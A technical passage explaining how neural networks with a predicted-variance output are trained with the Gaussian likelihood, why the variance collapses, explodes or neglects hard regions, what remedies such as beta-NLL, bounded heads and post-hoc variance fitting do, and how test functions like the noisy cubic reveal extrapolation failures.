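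### What the head learns at a training input

Suppose there are many measurements at one input x, and hold μ(x) fixed. The best constant variance was the MSE, and by the same derivation the best variance at x is the average squared residual there. Write m(x) for the true conditional mean. The average squared residual then splits into two parts:

σ²(x) = variance of y at x + (m(x) − μ(x))².

The first part is noise and the second is the squared misfit of the mean.

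Suppose four measurements have residuals of 1, −1, 2 and −2. The squared residuals average 2.5, so the average loss at a predicted variance v is ½ log v + 2.5/(2v).

| Predicted variance | ½ log v | 2.5/(2v) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | −0.235 | 2.000 | 1.765 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2.5 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.958 |
| 10 | 1.151 | 0.125 | 1.276 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted variance is 2.5. A variance four times too small raises the loss by 0.81, compared with only 0.32 for one four times too large.

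If the network's mean is too low by 1 at this input, the residuals become 2, 0, 3 and −1, and the best variance is the average of their squares, 3.5. This is the original 2.5 plus the squared error of the mean, 1. A perfect mean with noisier measurements could give the same variance, so 3.5 alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

Nix and Weigend used this mixture on recordings of a laser's fluctuating intensity. The main known noise was rounding to whole numbers, which causes an error of at most 0.5. Their network predicted standard deviations of up to 6.92, so where its predictions were that high, nearly all of the predicted error was misfit. The predicted error was larger at high intensities and near the edge of the region the data occupied. A variance head can therefore predict errors that are not noise, if those errors occur on the training data.

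Their other test used 1,000 training points and a known noise level that varied along a curve. On 100,000 fresh points from the same range, 67.0% of the errors fell within one predicted σ and 94.6% within two, close to the ideal 68.3% and 95.4%. The predicted σ had a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the error. The true σ reached only 0.58, because even a perfect σ can't predict how large a particular error will be. On the laser series, only 88% of the errors on new points fell within two predicted σ.

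Most datasets contain each input only once, so the head has to pool residuals from neighbouring inputs, and how well this works depends on how many neighbours there are. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, point out that with a known mean and no pooling, the best variance at a single point is its own squared residual. For Gaussian noise, a single squared residual is below the true variance 68% of the time, so an estimate based on few points is usually too small. They also note that networks train on small random batches, in which a point may have no near neighbours. In their one-dimensional example with 500 points, the fitted mean was almost perfect but the predicted variance was clearly too low. The same happened with 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, where the year-to-year scatter for each calendar day gives a reference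 value for the variance.

### When the variance shrinks to zero

Errors in σ inside the training range also affect any warning outside it, because the engineer sets the alarm threshold from in-range values of σ. Suppose the alarm goes off when σ exceeds its 99th percentile over in-range inputs. If the engineer computes that percentile on the training points and σ is too small there, ordinary new inputs may set off the alarm. If σ is too large in a badly fitted part of the range, the values there set the threshold, and the alarm misses an out-of-range input whose σ is only moderately raised.

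A large network can produce the first of these problems by fitting every training point exactly. Each squared residual is then zero, and the loss at each point reduces to ½ log σ², which has no lower limit. Every tenfold cut in σ lowers it by another 2.3. But a σ that is too small makes the loss on new data much higher. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the network has shrunk σ to 0.01, a new measurement 0.1 away from the prediction has a loss of about 45, compared with −1.8 for the correct σ.

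Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) analyse this failure in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (heteroskedastic means that the noise varies with the input). They argue that the unpenalised NLL has no solution for a fully flexible model, because one perfectly fitted point can send the loss to minus infinity. Penalising only the mean doesn't prevent this, since even a very smooth mean function can pass exactly through a data point by chance.

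The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Wong-Toi and colleagues show that it can make the network underfit the mean instead. With a small penalty on the mean and almost none on the variance, the loss is lowest when the predicted mean μ is flat and the predicted σ matches the size of each residual. μ is then useless as a prediction, because the network models all the structure in the data as noise.

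They trained many networks with different penalties to map where each outcome occurs. On simulated data and four small public datasets, the switch from flat to overfitted predictions was often abrupt, with a limited range of penalties giving good fits in between. To check that this wasn't peculiar to one architecture, they replaced the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions, penalised their slopes, and solved the resulting equations numerically. The pattern was similar, but its boundaries were less sharp.

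### When training neglects the hard regions

The division by σ² in the derivative for the mean can also leave part of the function unlearned. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrate this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), using a curve that a modest network should be able to fit, y = 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in 10⁵ updates when trained on squared error, but still fitted badly after 10⁷ when trained on the NLL.

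The network first fits roughly the best straight line through the data and raises σ to match the residuals. The errors above and below the line balance, so training barely changes it. At some point the network starts to fit one stretch of the curve well, and σ shrinks there, which gives that stretch more influence on the mean.

Well-fitted points can end up with far more influence on the mean than badly fitted ones. In a stretch that the network has fitted, σ and the typical error are both about 0.01, so the derivative of the NLL with respect to the predicted mean has a size of about 0.01/0.0001 = 100. Where the network still predicts a flat line through the sine, σ and the typical error are both about 0.28, and the derivative is about 3.5. The derivative is therefore about 28 times smaller at the badly fitted point, even though the error is 28 times larger. With squared error, the derivative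 would be 28 times larger there. Seitzer and colleagues describe the NLL as acting like squared error on a dataset that rarely includes the difficult points. In their example, the effective chance of drawing a point from the badly fitted region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The neglected points may be the important ones. In one of the paper's tasks, a network predicted how an object would slide when an agent acted on it. The NLL network assigned high variance to a fraction of the data, and these were the cases with non-trivial physical interactions. The targets in these cases contained little noise, but the network had not learned them.

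Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, reproduced the sine failure and found that longer training didn't fix it. They offer local minima as a second explanation and illustrate it with two groups of 100 points, one centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model can have a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. With the best variances for each candidate mean, the average loss is about 0.70 at a mean of 2, rises to 0.93 halfway between the groups, and falls to −0.10 at 5. Gradient descent that starts near 2 therefore stays there, although the loss is much lower at 5.

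Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trained several types of modern network on molecules, face photographs and tabular data, and generally did not see it. Compared with training with a constant variance, the plain NLL gave a slightly lower average error on some targets (0.291 against 0.308 on California house prices) and a slightly higher one on others. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the NLL on held-out data was at its best, which can happen before the mean has converged. Early stopping can't explain the sine curve result, where the fit was still poor after 10⁷ updates. So the failure does occur on small test functions, but a large network trained on real data won't necessarily have it.

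### A loss with its optimum at zero variance

Both failures so far arise from the correct loss. Singh found a σ that collapses for a simpler reason in the released code of the four-legged robot simulator. The network there has a mean and a σ, but the code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian, μ + σε with ε a standard normal variable, and takes the squared difference between that sample and the target. Let the target have true mean m and noise variance τ². The expected loss is

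(μ − m)² + σ² + τ²,

which is squared bias plus predicted variance plus noise. Gradient descent can reduce the first two terms, and it reduces the second by sending σ to zero. If the mean is perfect and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a network that reports σ = 0.1 has twice the loss of one that reports σ = 0.

The loss still trains the mean correctly, so accurate predictions don't reveal the mistake. Singh tested the released head on synthetic data with noise that varied 25-fold over the input range. With the sampled loss, the predicted σ was 22 times too small and didn't follow the changes in the noise. With the likelihood loss, which the released code includes but doesn't use, the ratio of predicted to true noise was 0.98.

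During training, the range available to σ shrank at a nearly constant rate, about the size of the optimiser's ordinary step. The final σ therefore depends heavily on how long training lasted. The robot model's developers had interpreted their low σ as a sign that the environment contained little randomness, but this loss would push σ down however noisy the environment was. Singh looked at 13 public repositories and found the same kind of head in ten and an option to train it with the sampled loss in one, so the error may be rare. (The simulator's penalty does not use this σ.)

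### Warm-up and separate penalties

Nix and Weigend had already noticed that the NLL can lead to bad local minima early in training, and they proposed a remedy in three phases. The first phase splits the data into halves A and B and trains only the mean on A, with the variance held constant. All points then have equal influence, so a poor start cannot make training ignore any of them. The second phase freezes the mean and trains the variance output to predict the squared errors on B, because the mean may have overfitted A, which would make the residuals there too small. The third phase splits the data again and trains the mean and variance together on the full NLL.

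In their synthetic test, the last phase also improved the predicted mean. Its squared error on new points, as a fraction of the target's total variance, fell from 0.593 to 0.570. The true function would score 0.563. Most of the improvement was in the low-noise part of the curve, as expected with weighted regression.

Later users often left out the warm-up. Sluijterman and colleagues restored it and found that it fixed the sine example, although the variance still overfitted slightly. This is probably because a warm-up lets the mean start fitting before the variance is trained, but doesn't stop σ from shrinking once the residuals are small. They also compared training both outputs together after the warm-up with training the variance alone. According to statistical theory, joint training should work better, but they saw no substantial difference.

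Their other recommendation is to penalise the weights of the mean and the variance by different amounts. A function that varies less needs a stronger penalty, and the mean and the noise need not vary equally. For example, the noise may be constant around a complicated curve. For linear models, they derive that the best penalty is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by the sum of their squares. The coefficients of the log variance generally differ from those of the mean, so the best penalties differ too.

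Four networks were trained without a warm-up on the parabola x² between −1 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 + 0.2x². All had the same penalty on the mean, but the penalty on the variance weakened from one network to the next. The strongest variance penalty forced the predicted standard deviation σ to be constant, and the second strongest gave a good fit of both the mean and σ. With a weaker penalty, the network raised σ on the right-hand side instead of learning the curve there. With no variance penalty, it failed to learn the mean at all. Penalizing the variance more strongly than the mean also fixed training on the sine example without a warm-up.

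Two penalties mean two settings to tune. Wong-Toi and colleagues reduce this to one by writing the total loss as

ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ · (penalty on mean) + (1 − γ) · (penalty on variance)]

and searching only the line ρ = 1 − γ. According to their map of outcomes, this line runs from the flat fits to the overfitted ones and crosses the good zone on the way. It still requires training a network for every point tried on the line.

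### β-NLL and faithful heads

Seitzer and colleagues change the influence of each data point directly. Their loss, β-NLL, multiplies the NLL at each point by a power of the predicted variance:

ℓ_β = ⌊σ^(2β)⌋ · [½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)]

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient, which tells the optimiser to treat the factor as a constant. Without it, the network could lower the loss by adjusting the factor itself. The derivatives become

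∂ℓ_β/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

∂ℓ_β/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ^(4−2β)).

Both derivatives are still zero on average at the same mean and variance, so the optimum is unchanged. With β = 0 the loss is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the derivative with respect to the mean is the same as for squared error. In the sine example with β = 0, an error in the fitted stretch counts 800 times as much as an error of the same size in the neglected stretch. The factor falls to 28 at β = 0.5, and at β = 1 the two errors count equally.

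Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. This setting solved the sine problem across a range of network sizes and learning rates. On the sliding-object task it cut the root-mean-square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as with squared error (0.0068). On 12 small public datasets it usually predicted the mean better than the ordinary NLL did, with an equal or better likelihood. The exceptions included a dataset on yacht hulls, where the error rose from 1.22 to 2.35. Plain squared error was statistically tied for the best mean on all 12 datasets, so predicting a variance still reduced accuracy somewhat, even with the improved loss.

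β-NLL also doesn't remove the risk of collapse. In experiments by Wong-Toi and colleagues, it had a squared error of about 340 on the yacht data. Always predicting the average would score around 1, and their own tuned penalties scored 0.01. Seitzer and colleagues got ordinary errors on the same dataset, so the large error probably depends on other training choices.

*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) criticises β-NLL for two reasons. The first is that its proponents reported likelihoods and errors but did not check whether the variances were calibrated, except by comparing σ with known noise on a toy curve. The second is that even at β = 1, gradients from the variance output still reach the shared trunk, where they can disturb the features used to predict the mean.

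Stirn and colleagues' alternative guarantees that adding a variance head does not make the mean any worse. It trains the mean on squared error alone and the variance output on the NLL, with stop-gradients on both the mean and the trunk so that the NLL changes neither. They prove that with the same random seed, every update to the mean and the trunk is identical to the update in a network without a variance head, and they call such a head faithful. The drawback is that the variance head can only use features the trunk learned for predicting the mean.

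### Fitting the variance afterwards

That drawback can be serious if the mean and noise depend on different inputs. Jordahn and colleagues give the example of a target whose mean depends only on one input, x₁, and whose noise depends only on another, x₂. A network trained to predict the mean doesn't need x₂ and may discard it before the last layer. If it does, a variance head attached to that layer can't recover it.

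Their method trains an ordinary network for the mean, freezes it, and then fits small variance heads to its hidden layers, which may still contain such information. Each head passes a weighted sum of one layer's values through softplus and is trained on held-out data with the NLL. The network has not fitted the held-out points, so their residuals don't shrink to zero and neither does σ. The final prediction averages the Gaussians, one per layer, all with the same mean. The method is close to the second phase of Nix and Weigend's procedure, extended to many layers.

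Jordahn and colleagues compared their method with plain NLL, a variant with different parameters, β-NLL and faithful heads. They used a collection of small molecules with ten properties to predict, a set of face photographs labelled by age, and two tabular datasets. To make the comparison fair, they multiplied each competing method's variance by one constant fitted on the same held-out data. Without that correction, the competing methods' variances were near zero and their likelihoods extremely poor.

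With it, the later-fitted heads did well. On one of the molecular energies, their test NLL was −3.46 and the best competitor's was −2.98, so they gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability density on geometric average. On several other properties, the difference was only a few hundredths. β-NLL was better on California house prices (0.434 against 0.519) and on polarisability, a molecular property for which the frozen network also had a less accurate mean. Faithful heads often had the worst likelihood of the methods with a variable σ, which is consistent with the worry about missing features.

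Jordahn and colleagues observed that the collapsed variances often still ranked the inputs correctly and were wrong mainly in scale. Multiplying every σ by one constant changes neither a rank correlation nor an AUROC. So after this kind of collapse the error bars are the wrong size, but their order may still be usable, as long as the engineer sets both the scale and the alarm threshold on data that the network hasn't fitted. Rescaling doesn't correct the neglect of hard regions, because in that case σ is too large in some places and not in others.

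On one of the molecular energies, just 200 held-out points, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough to give a better likelihood than the competing methods. Small neural networks, tried as more flexible heads, at best matched the weighted sums they replaced, and they failed badly when their penalty was poorly chosen.

The approach also suits networks that take too much compute to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to two models that predict molecular energies after training on 100 million molecules. Compared with a constant variance, fitting σ on 10,000 held-out molecules improved the NLL from 0.290 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.354 to −1.94 for the other. When they discarded the predictions with the highest σ, the average error of the rest fell almost as fast as if they had discarded the predictions with the largest true errors. The held-out and test molecules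 were random parts of one validation set, so this test measures how well σ ranks errors among inputs like those used to fit it.

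## What the predicted variance does beyond the training range

Like the MSE, the NLL sums over training points only, so outside the data it constrains the variance output no more than the mean. In a ReLU network, the raw variance output s, before an exponential or softplus makes it positive, has finitely many kinks, like the mean, and is a straight line beyond the last one.

That argument holds for any loss. The theorem of Xu and colleagues on how quickly the slope settles assumes squared loss, so it is less certain how soon a raw variance output becomes straight. The worked examples below assume that it is straight from the edge of the training range outward, with slope b. The predicted standard deviation at the edge is σ₀.

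### What happens to a straight line when it has to be positive

With an exponential, s is the log variance. At a distance t past the edge,

σ = σ₀ · e^(bt/2),

where the 2 comes from taking the square root of the variance. If b is positive, σ explodes. If b is zero, σ keeps its edge value forever, and if b is negative, σ collapses towards zero.

Softplus, log(1 + eˢ), is close to s when s is large and positive, and close to eˢ when s is large and negative. If s rises linearly, the variance therefore grows linearly too, and σ grows only like the square root of the distance. If s falls linearly, σ decays to zero about as fast as it does with the exponential.

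The six-unit network for x² has an error of 56 at x = 10. Suppose its variance head predicts σ = 0.5 at the edge, x = 3. The σ at x = 10 then depends on b and on the choice of function:

| Slope of s per unit of x | σ, exponential | Error | σ, softplus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16.6 | 3.4σ | 2.4 | 23σ |
| +0.5 | 2.9 | 19σ | 1.5 | 37σ |
| 0 | 0.5 | 112σ | 0.5 | 112σ |
| −0.5 | 0.087 | 640σ | 0.092 | 610σ |

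The mean and its error are the same in every row. Even in the best case, the error is 3.4σ, which should occur less than once in a thousand predictions if the error bars are right.

Going further out doesn't lead to a correct size either. With the exponential and a slope of 1, σ catches up with the error near x = 14 and then overshoots. At x = 20 it is about 2,460, while the error is 306. With softplus σ falls further and further behind, because the error grows with the square of the distance. (An exponential can also overflow. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a log variance with a slope of 1 gives an infinite variance about 90 units past the edge.)

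The same difference between the exponential and softplus appears in much simpler statistical models. *Using the Softplus Function to Construct Alternative Link Functions* (2021) describes a regression on rental durations in which σ depends on the time of day and on whether it is a weekend. With the exponential, a weekend multiplied σ by about 1.48 at any hour, and the combined effects made σ grow almost explosively. Softplus made σ grow much more slowly because the effects add instead of multiplying. Many networks, including the baseline model in *Variational Variance* (2020), apply softplus to the variance. Applying it to σ instead would make the σ of a ReLU head grow linearly with distance, which is still too slow for the x² network.

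### Where the edge slope comes from

The most obvious source of the trend is the noise. If the scatter in the targets grows towards the right-hand edge, training gives s a positive slope there, and the line continues with that slope beyond the data. This may be a sensible forecast of the noise, but it is not a response to the lack of data. On the test function of Detlefsen and colleagues, for example, the noise grows from left to right, so its outward trend is downward at the left edge and upward at the right.

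Misfit can also give the line a slope, because the variance head learns the squared misfit of the mean along with the noise. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020), Abbas, Sokota and colleagues found that when a network was too small to fit a wavy curve, its learned variance followed the errors inside the training range. If such errors grow towards the edge of the range, σ grows too. The x² network's σ does not grow this way, because the gap between the parabola and its chords has the same shape in every interval.

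Part of the slope may come from the random initial weights. If the training data stop at x = 3, a hidden unit relu(x − 4) outputs zero at every training point. The loss gradients for its weights are therefore also zero, and gradient descent leaves them at their initial values. Beyond x = 4 the unit becomes active and adds a random amount to the slope of s. Training with another seed would give a different slope with the same training loss.

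Even inside the training range, the learned trend can vary a lot between seeds. In Singh's synthetic test with 25-fold noise, the heads trained with the likelihood loss got the average level of σ right, but not its trend. Singh measured the slope of the logarithm of the predicted σ against that of the true σ, where a slope of 1 would mean that the head follows the noise perfectly. Over three seeds, the slope ranged from 0.008 to 0.35. In a run of twenty seeds, only 11 produced a slope above the smallest detectable value, about 0.003. Longer training might have reduced these differences. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) notes that seeds differ more where data are scarce, although it studies a different signal, the spread of repeated predictions with randomly disabled units.

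Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes the leftover slopes because no gradient opposes it in a unit that is inactive on all the data. It also weakens trends that the data support. A penalty on the variance can stabilise training, but a strong enough one makes σ constant. Outside the training range, a constant σ gives no better warning than the ±√MSE that the variance head was supposed to replace.

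The architecture also affects the predicted variance beyond the training range. With a shared trunk, s is a weighted sum of the same features as the mean. If the variance output of the x² network uses the mean's six units with weights a₁ to a₆, the slope of s beyond x = 3 is a₁ + a₂ + a₃, since the other three units are off. Setting all six weights to zero can fit constant noise exactly, but σ then stays at 0.5 however large the error becomes. In the faithful design of Stirn and colleagues, the variance loss cannot change the trunk, so the features outside the data depend only on how training fitted the mean.

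Separate layers give the variance its own features, but the loss is computed only on the training data, so it still doesn't train the variance to rise outside that data. Detlefsen and colleagues used a separate variance network, and its predicted σ did not increase beyond their data.

With other activation functions, s continues differently beyond the training range, as does the mean. If the variance head uses tanh units, s and therefore σ level off at values that may be higher or lower than those at the edge of the range.

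The starting value σ₀ also matters because every σ in the exponential column is proportional to it. An overfitted network may have a σ₀ close to zero, and Jordahn and colleagues point out that the collapse accelerates as σ shrinks. If overfitting had reduced σ₀ from 0.5 to 0.05 in the x² example, the error at x = 10 would be 34σ in the best row and 1,120σ in the flat row.

### Collapse and explosion on unseen states

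In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) ran into this while training simulated robots. Their method, PETS, trains networks to predict the mean and variance of a robot's next state from its current state and action. A planner then uses the networks to simulate many action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. As the robot learns, the planner often runs the networks on states that are not in the training data.

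On such states the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the fact that no loss term regulates the variance away from the training points. They don't say how often it happened or which failure was more common, so the observation shows little more than that both occur in practice. An exponential head produces the collapse when b is negative and the explosion when b is positive. The networks used the swish activation rather than ReLU, but the network Rocha and colleagues measured, which used the closely related GELU, also kept a nonzero slope on both sides of its data.

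An exploding variance is a problem for this planner because it predicts several steps ahead by sampling each next state from the predicted Gaussian and feeding it back in. A sample from a very wide Gaussian can be far from any state the robot could reach, and the next prediction then starts from there.

The remedy is to limit the log variance to a range between two learned numbers, m and M:

s′ = M − softplus(M − s)

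log σ² = m + softplus(s′ − m)

If s is far below M, softplus(M − s) is nearly M − s, so s′ is nearly s. If s is far above M, the softplus is nearly zero, so s′ is nearly M. The first line therefore sets a smooth ceiling at M, and the second similarly sets a smooth floor at m. Training adjusts both bounds. The likelihood raises M if noisy training points need a larger variance, and a small penalty pulls M down, so that it ends up near the largest variance in the training data. A matching penalty pushes m up towards the smallest variance.

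Chua and colleagues report that the bounds helped significantly. However, the ceiling keeps σ at an unfamiliar input from rising much above its value at the noisiest training input. Suppose the x² network's σ ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 on the training data. With the ceiling, the error at x = 10 is about 112σ even if s rises steeply, compared with 3.4σ for the unbounded head with a slope of 1. If σ collapses instead, the floor helps only a little at x = 10, where the error is 560σ with it and 640σ without it, but it helps more further out.

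A bounded head can still flag some inputs outside the training range. If only a few training inputs are very noisy, the alarm threshold may lie well below the ceiling M, so a σ that reaches M will trigger the alarm. But the alarm can't distinguish such an input from a noisy one within the training range, and two inputs at the ceiling have almost the same σ even if one is much further from the data. If the noise is constant, M and m should end up close together, so σ can barely change.

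PETS trains five networks on resampled data and uses their disagreement, rather than these variances, to warn of inputs the networks have learned little about. It was therefore reasonable to give up the rising σ to keep samples stable. Someone who copies the head without the other networks loses the warning from their disagreement.

The head has been widely copied. All ten repositories with a bounded head in Singh's September 2026 survey use this construction, and the four-legged robot simulator's code has almost the same two lines, with log σ in place of the log variance. In two of the ten, the bounds stay fixed unless the user turns on training for them. While they are fixed, the largest possible σ is set in the code and need not match the noise in the data. Singh chose the repositories by searching, so they are not a representative sample.

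Other designs use cruder limits. *Forecasting the Number of Harvest-ready Fruits of Sweet Peppers* (2026) describes a greenhouse model that passes the raw variance through softplus and then clamps it for numerical stability. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) observe in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* that practical implementations rely on an arbitrary lower threshold for the variance. Such a floor prevents division by zero but doesn't make σ rise outside the training range.

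### When a threshold on σ works

For an alarm to go off at an out-of-range input, σ has to rise in that direction and the input has to be far enough out. If the alarm threshold is τ and the head uses an exponential with positive b, σ reaches the threshold at a distance of

t = (2/b) · log(τ/σ₀).

Suppose σ is 0.5 at the edge of the x² network's range but reaches 1 in a noisier part of the range, so the engineer sets τ = 1. With a slope of 1, the alarm starts at x = 4.4, where the error is 3.3. With a slope of 0.5, it starts at x = 5.8, where the error is 10, and with a slope of 0.1, it starts at x = 16.9, where the error is about 206. Softplus with a slope of 0.5 starts the alarm at x = 6.6, where the error is about 17. The threshold therefore works best if the noise is highest at the edge and still rising there.

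The same head can succeed on one side of the data and fail on the other. If the noise increases steadily from left to right, with the log variance rising by 0.5 per unit from x = −3 to x = 3 and σ again 0.5 at the right-hand edge, then σ is 0.11 at the left-hand edge. If the predicted log variance continues along the same line in both directions, σ is 2.9 at x = 10 and 0.019 at x = −10. The x² network is symmetric, so its error is 56 at both points, which is 19σ on the right and 2,900σ on the left.

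Every input to the right of the training range has a higher σ than any training input, and every input to the left has a lower one, so the detection AUROC is 1 on the right and 0 on the left. If half the test inputs come from each side, the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a constant error bar. Someone who tested only inputs to the right would conclude that σ detects out-of-range inputs perfectly.

A gap in the middle of the training range is harder for this kind of alarm to detect. If no hidden unit switches inside the gap, s is linear across it. Both the exponential and softplus preserve order, so σ in the gap lies between its values at the two edges and can't exceed a threshold set above them. σ can rise above both edge values only if s has kinks inside the gap, and nothing in the training data encourages kinks there.

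With many input variables, each direction has its own edge slope. If s were a single linear function of the inputs, then whenever σ rose in one direction, it would fall in the opposite direction. The kinks of a ReLU network remove this constraint, so σ may rise in most directions, only a few, or none.

An engineer can check whether σ rises outside the training range before relying on it as a warning. Measuring an extrapolation error requires true values outside that range, but computing σ requires only inputs. The engineer can therefore compute σ along many lines leading away from the data, and repeat this with networks trained from other seeds. If σ falls or stays flat along some of those lines, the warning will miss inputs there, however well it worked on held-out data.

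## Test functions that show the failure

Researchers usually demonstrate these failures on a function of one input. They choose formulas for the true function and the noise, draw training points from a limited interval, and plot the network's mean and error bars over a wider one. Because they chose the formulas, they know the right answer outside the training range too. The noise formula needs as much care as the true function, since a variance head may continue the noise trend outside that range.

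### The x sin(x) experiment

Detlefsen and colleagues built their case around this function:

y = x · sin(x) + 0.3 ε₁ + 0.3 x ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal variables. The training set had 500 points, with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 √(1 + x²), which grows from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3.0 at x = 10. One plot can therefore show whether σ has the right size inside the training range, follows the tenfold change in noise, and rises outside it.

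The basic model had one network for the mean and another for the variance, each with a single hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. A softplus kept the variance positive. Both networks were trained on the NLL for 10,000 steps. As described earlier, the predicted mean was almost perfect between 0 and 10, but the variance was too small there and didn't increase outside that range.

As a rough estimate, if the mean continues along the tangent at x = 10, it reaches −23.3 at x = 12, where the true value is −6.4. That error of 16.9 is 4.7 times the noise at that input, so even a head that predicted the noise perfectly would have error bars that were far too short. Extrapolating to the left is much easier, because the tangent at x = 0 is flat and the true value at x = −2 is still only 1.8.

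It is a little surprising that the predicted variance didn't rise to the right of 10, because the noise keeps growing there and the head could have continued that trend. Perhaps the head hadn't learned the trend well near the edge, since its variance was already too small inside the range. The plot shows only one fit, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

Detlefsen and colleagues then compared six methods on the same data: the basic model, a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, a network with dropout, an ensemble of five copies of the basic model, and their own method. A Gaussian process predicts from an assumed correlation between the function's values at any two inputs. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution on its weights. The dropout method disables random units and measures how much the prediction changes. They required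 a method to follow the changing noise, give high variance outside the data, and not underestimate the variance inside. Only their own method met all three criteria.

Some of the other methods had little chance of meeting the first criterion. A standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise at every input, and the dropout network was trained on squared error alone, so it had no output for the noise. Detlefsen and colleagues advise care with strict comparisons, because the Bayesian network and dropout mainly measure uncertainty from lack of knowledge, while the basic model, the ensemble and their own method use variance networks to estimate all the uncertainty.

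Their method makes four changes to the basic model. Each training batch contains neighbouring points, so the variance in each place is estimated from several residuals. Training never updates the mean and the variance at the same time. The network predicts a distribution over possible variances instead of one value, which gives the prediction heavier tails. Finally, the variance moves towards a preset value as the distance from the data grows. If the preset value is high, this last change makes the method meet the second criterion by construction. Meeting it therefore confirms that the design works as intended, but is not evidence of what a variance head learns from data.

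The proposed method's advantage inside the training range was smaller on real data. On the 130-year temperature record, it estimated the variance most accurately, but the ensemble and the Gaussian process were nearly as accurate. The basic model, the Bayesian network and dropout all severely underestimated the variance.

### The cubic with constant noise

The most widely used test function is older. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew 20 inputs uniformly between −4 and 4 and computed

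y = x³ + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They fitted networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and plotted error bars of ±3σ. Their aim was to compare fast approximations to a Bayesian neural network. As a reference they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that draws samples from the distribution over weights, and they judged each approximation by its closeness to the HMC result. A method could do well by that standard even if its error bars missed the cubic.

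With constant noise, the correct σ is 3 everywhere in the range, so there is no noise trend for a variance head to extrapolate. If the predicted σ rises beyond x = ±4, the cause must be something else, such as misfit near the edge or leftover random weights. The cubic also moves away quickly from its tangent at the edge. At a distance t past either edge, the gap between them is 12t² + t³, which is 13 at x = 5 and 56 at x = 6, or about 4 and 19 times the noise.

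The test's weakness is its small number of training points. A σ estimated from 20 residuals can be far off even inside the training range, so the test mixes the effect of having few training points with the effect of extrapolating beyond them.

*Ensemble Neural Networks (ENN)* (2019) varies the training interval, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of missing data. It refits the cubic with 10 points between −2 and 2, then with more points from wider intervals, up to 24 points between −5 and 5. One interval is asymmetric, with 22 points between −4 and 5. The input x = 4.5 is out of range when the data stop at 4 and in range when they stop at 5, while the true value and the noise there stay the same. A signal that responds to missing data should therefore drop at 4.5 when the upper limit moves from 4 to 5. The paper uses the experiment to illustrate a method for training ensembles without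 gradients, but the same comparison would work for a variance head.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used the 20-point cubic to examine a common shortcut, in which someone trains several networks on squared error and uses the spread of their predictions as the error bar. They found that networks trained on the NLL gave better uncertainty than this shortcut, and that combining several such networks helped further, especially far from the data. The combined variance is

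σ*² = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ,

where μₘ and σₘ are the outputs of network m. The second term is the ensemble disagreement. Suppose that at x = 6 every head still predicts σ = 3, while the means scatter with a standard deviation of 20. The combined σ* is then 20.2, and a plot of σ* has an impressively wide band although no variance head has reacted at all.

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) made the same kind of plot for a real series, the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Carbon dioxide rises from year to year and also varies with the seasons, so a network has to continue both a trend and a cycle. A ReLU network may extend the rise, but it eventually stops reproducing the seasonal cycle.

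### Data with a gap in the middle

*Bayesian Predictive Coding* (2025) uses the cubic with the same noise but takes half of the inputs from −5 to −3 and half from 3 to 5. This tests whether the error bars widen in the gap between the two groups. A variance head can't produce that widening if its raw output is a straight line across the gap.

A prediction in the gap can be accurate by luck. If the predicted mean is a straight line from −27 at x = −3 to 27 at x = 3, its error is |x³ − 9x|. This error reaches 10.4, about 3.5 times the noise, near x = ±1.7, but it is zero at x = 0, so someone who checked only the middle of the gap would miss it.

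Another gapped dataset has noise that is more complicated than it looks. Louizos and Welling, in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors* (2016), took it from earlier work by Osband and colleagues. It has 12 inputs between 0 and 0.6, 8 inputs between 0.8 and 1, and targets

y = (x + ε) + sin(4(x + ε)) + sin(13(x + ε)),

where ε has a standard deviation of 0.03. They fitted networks with two hidden layers of 50 units and varied the activation between ReLU, cosine and tanh, so the plots also let a reader compare how different activations cross the gap.

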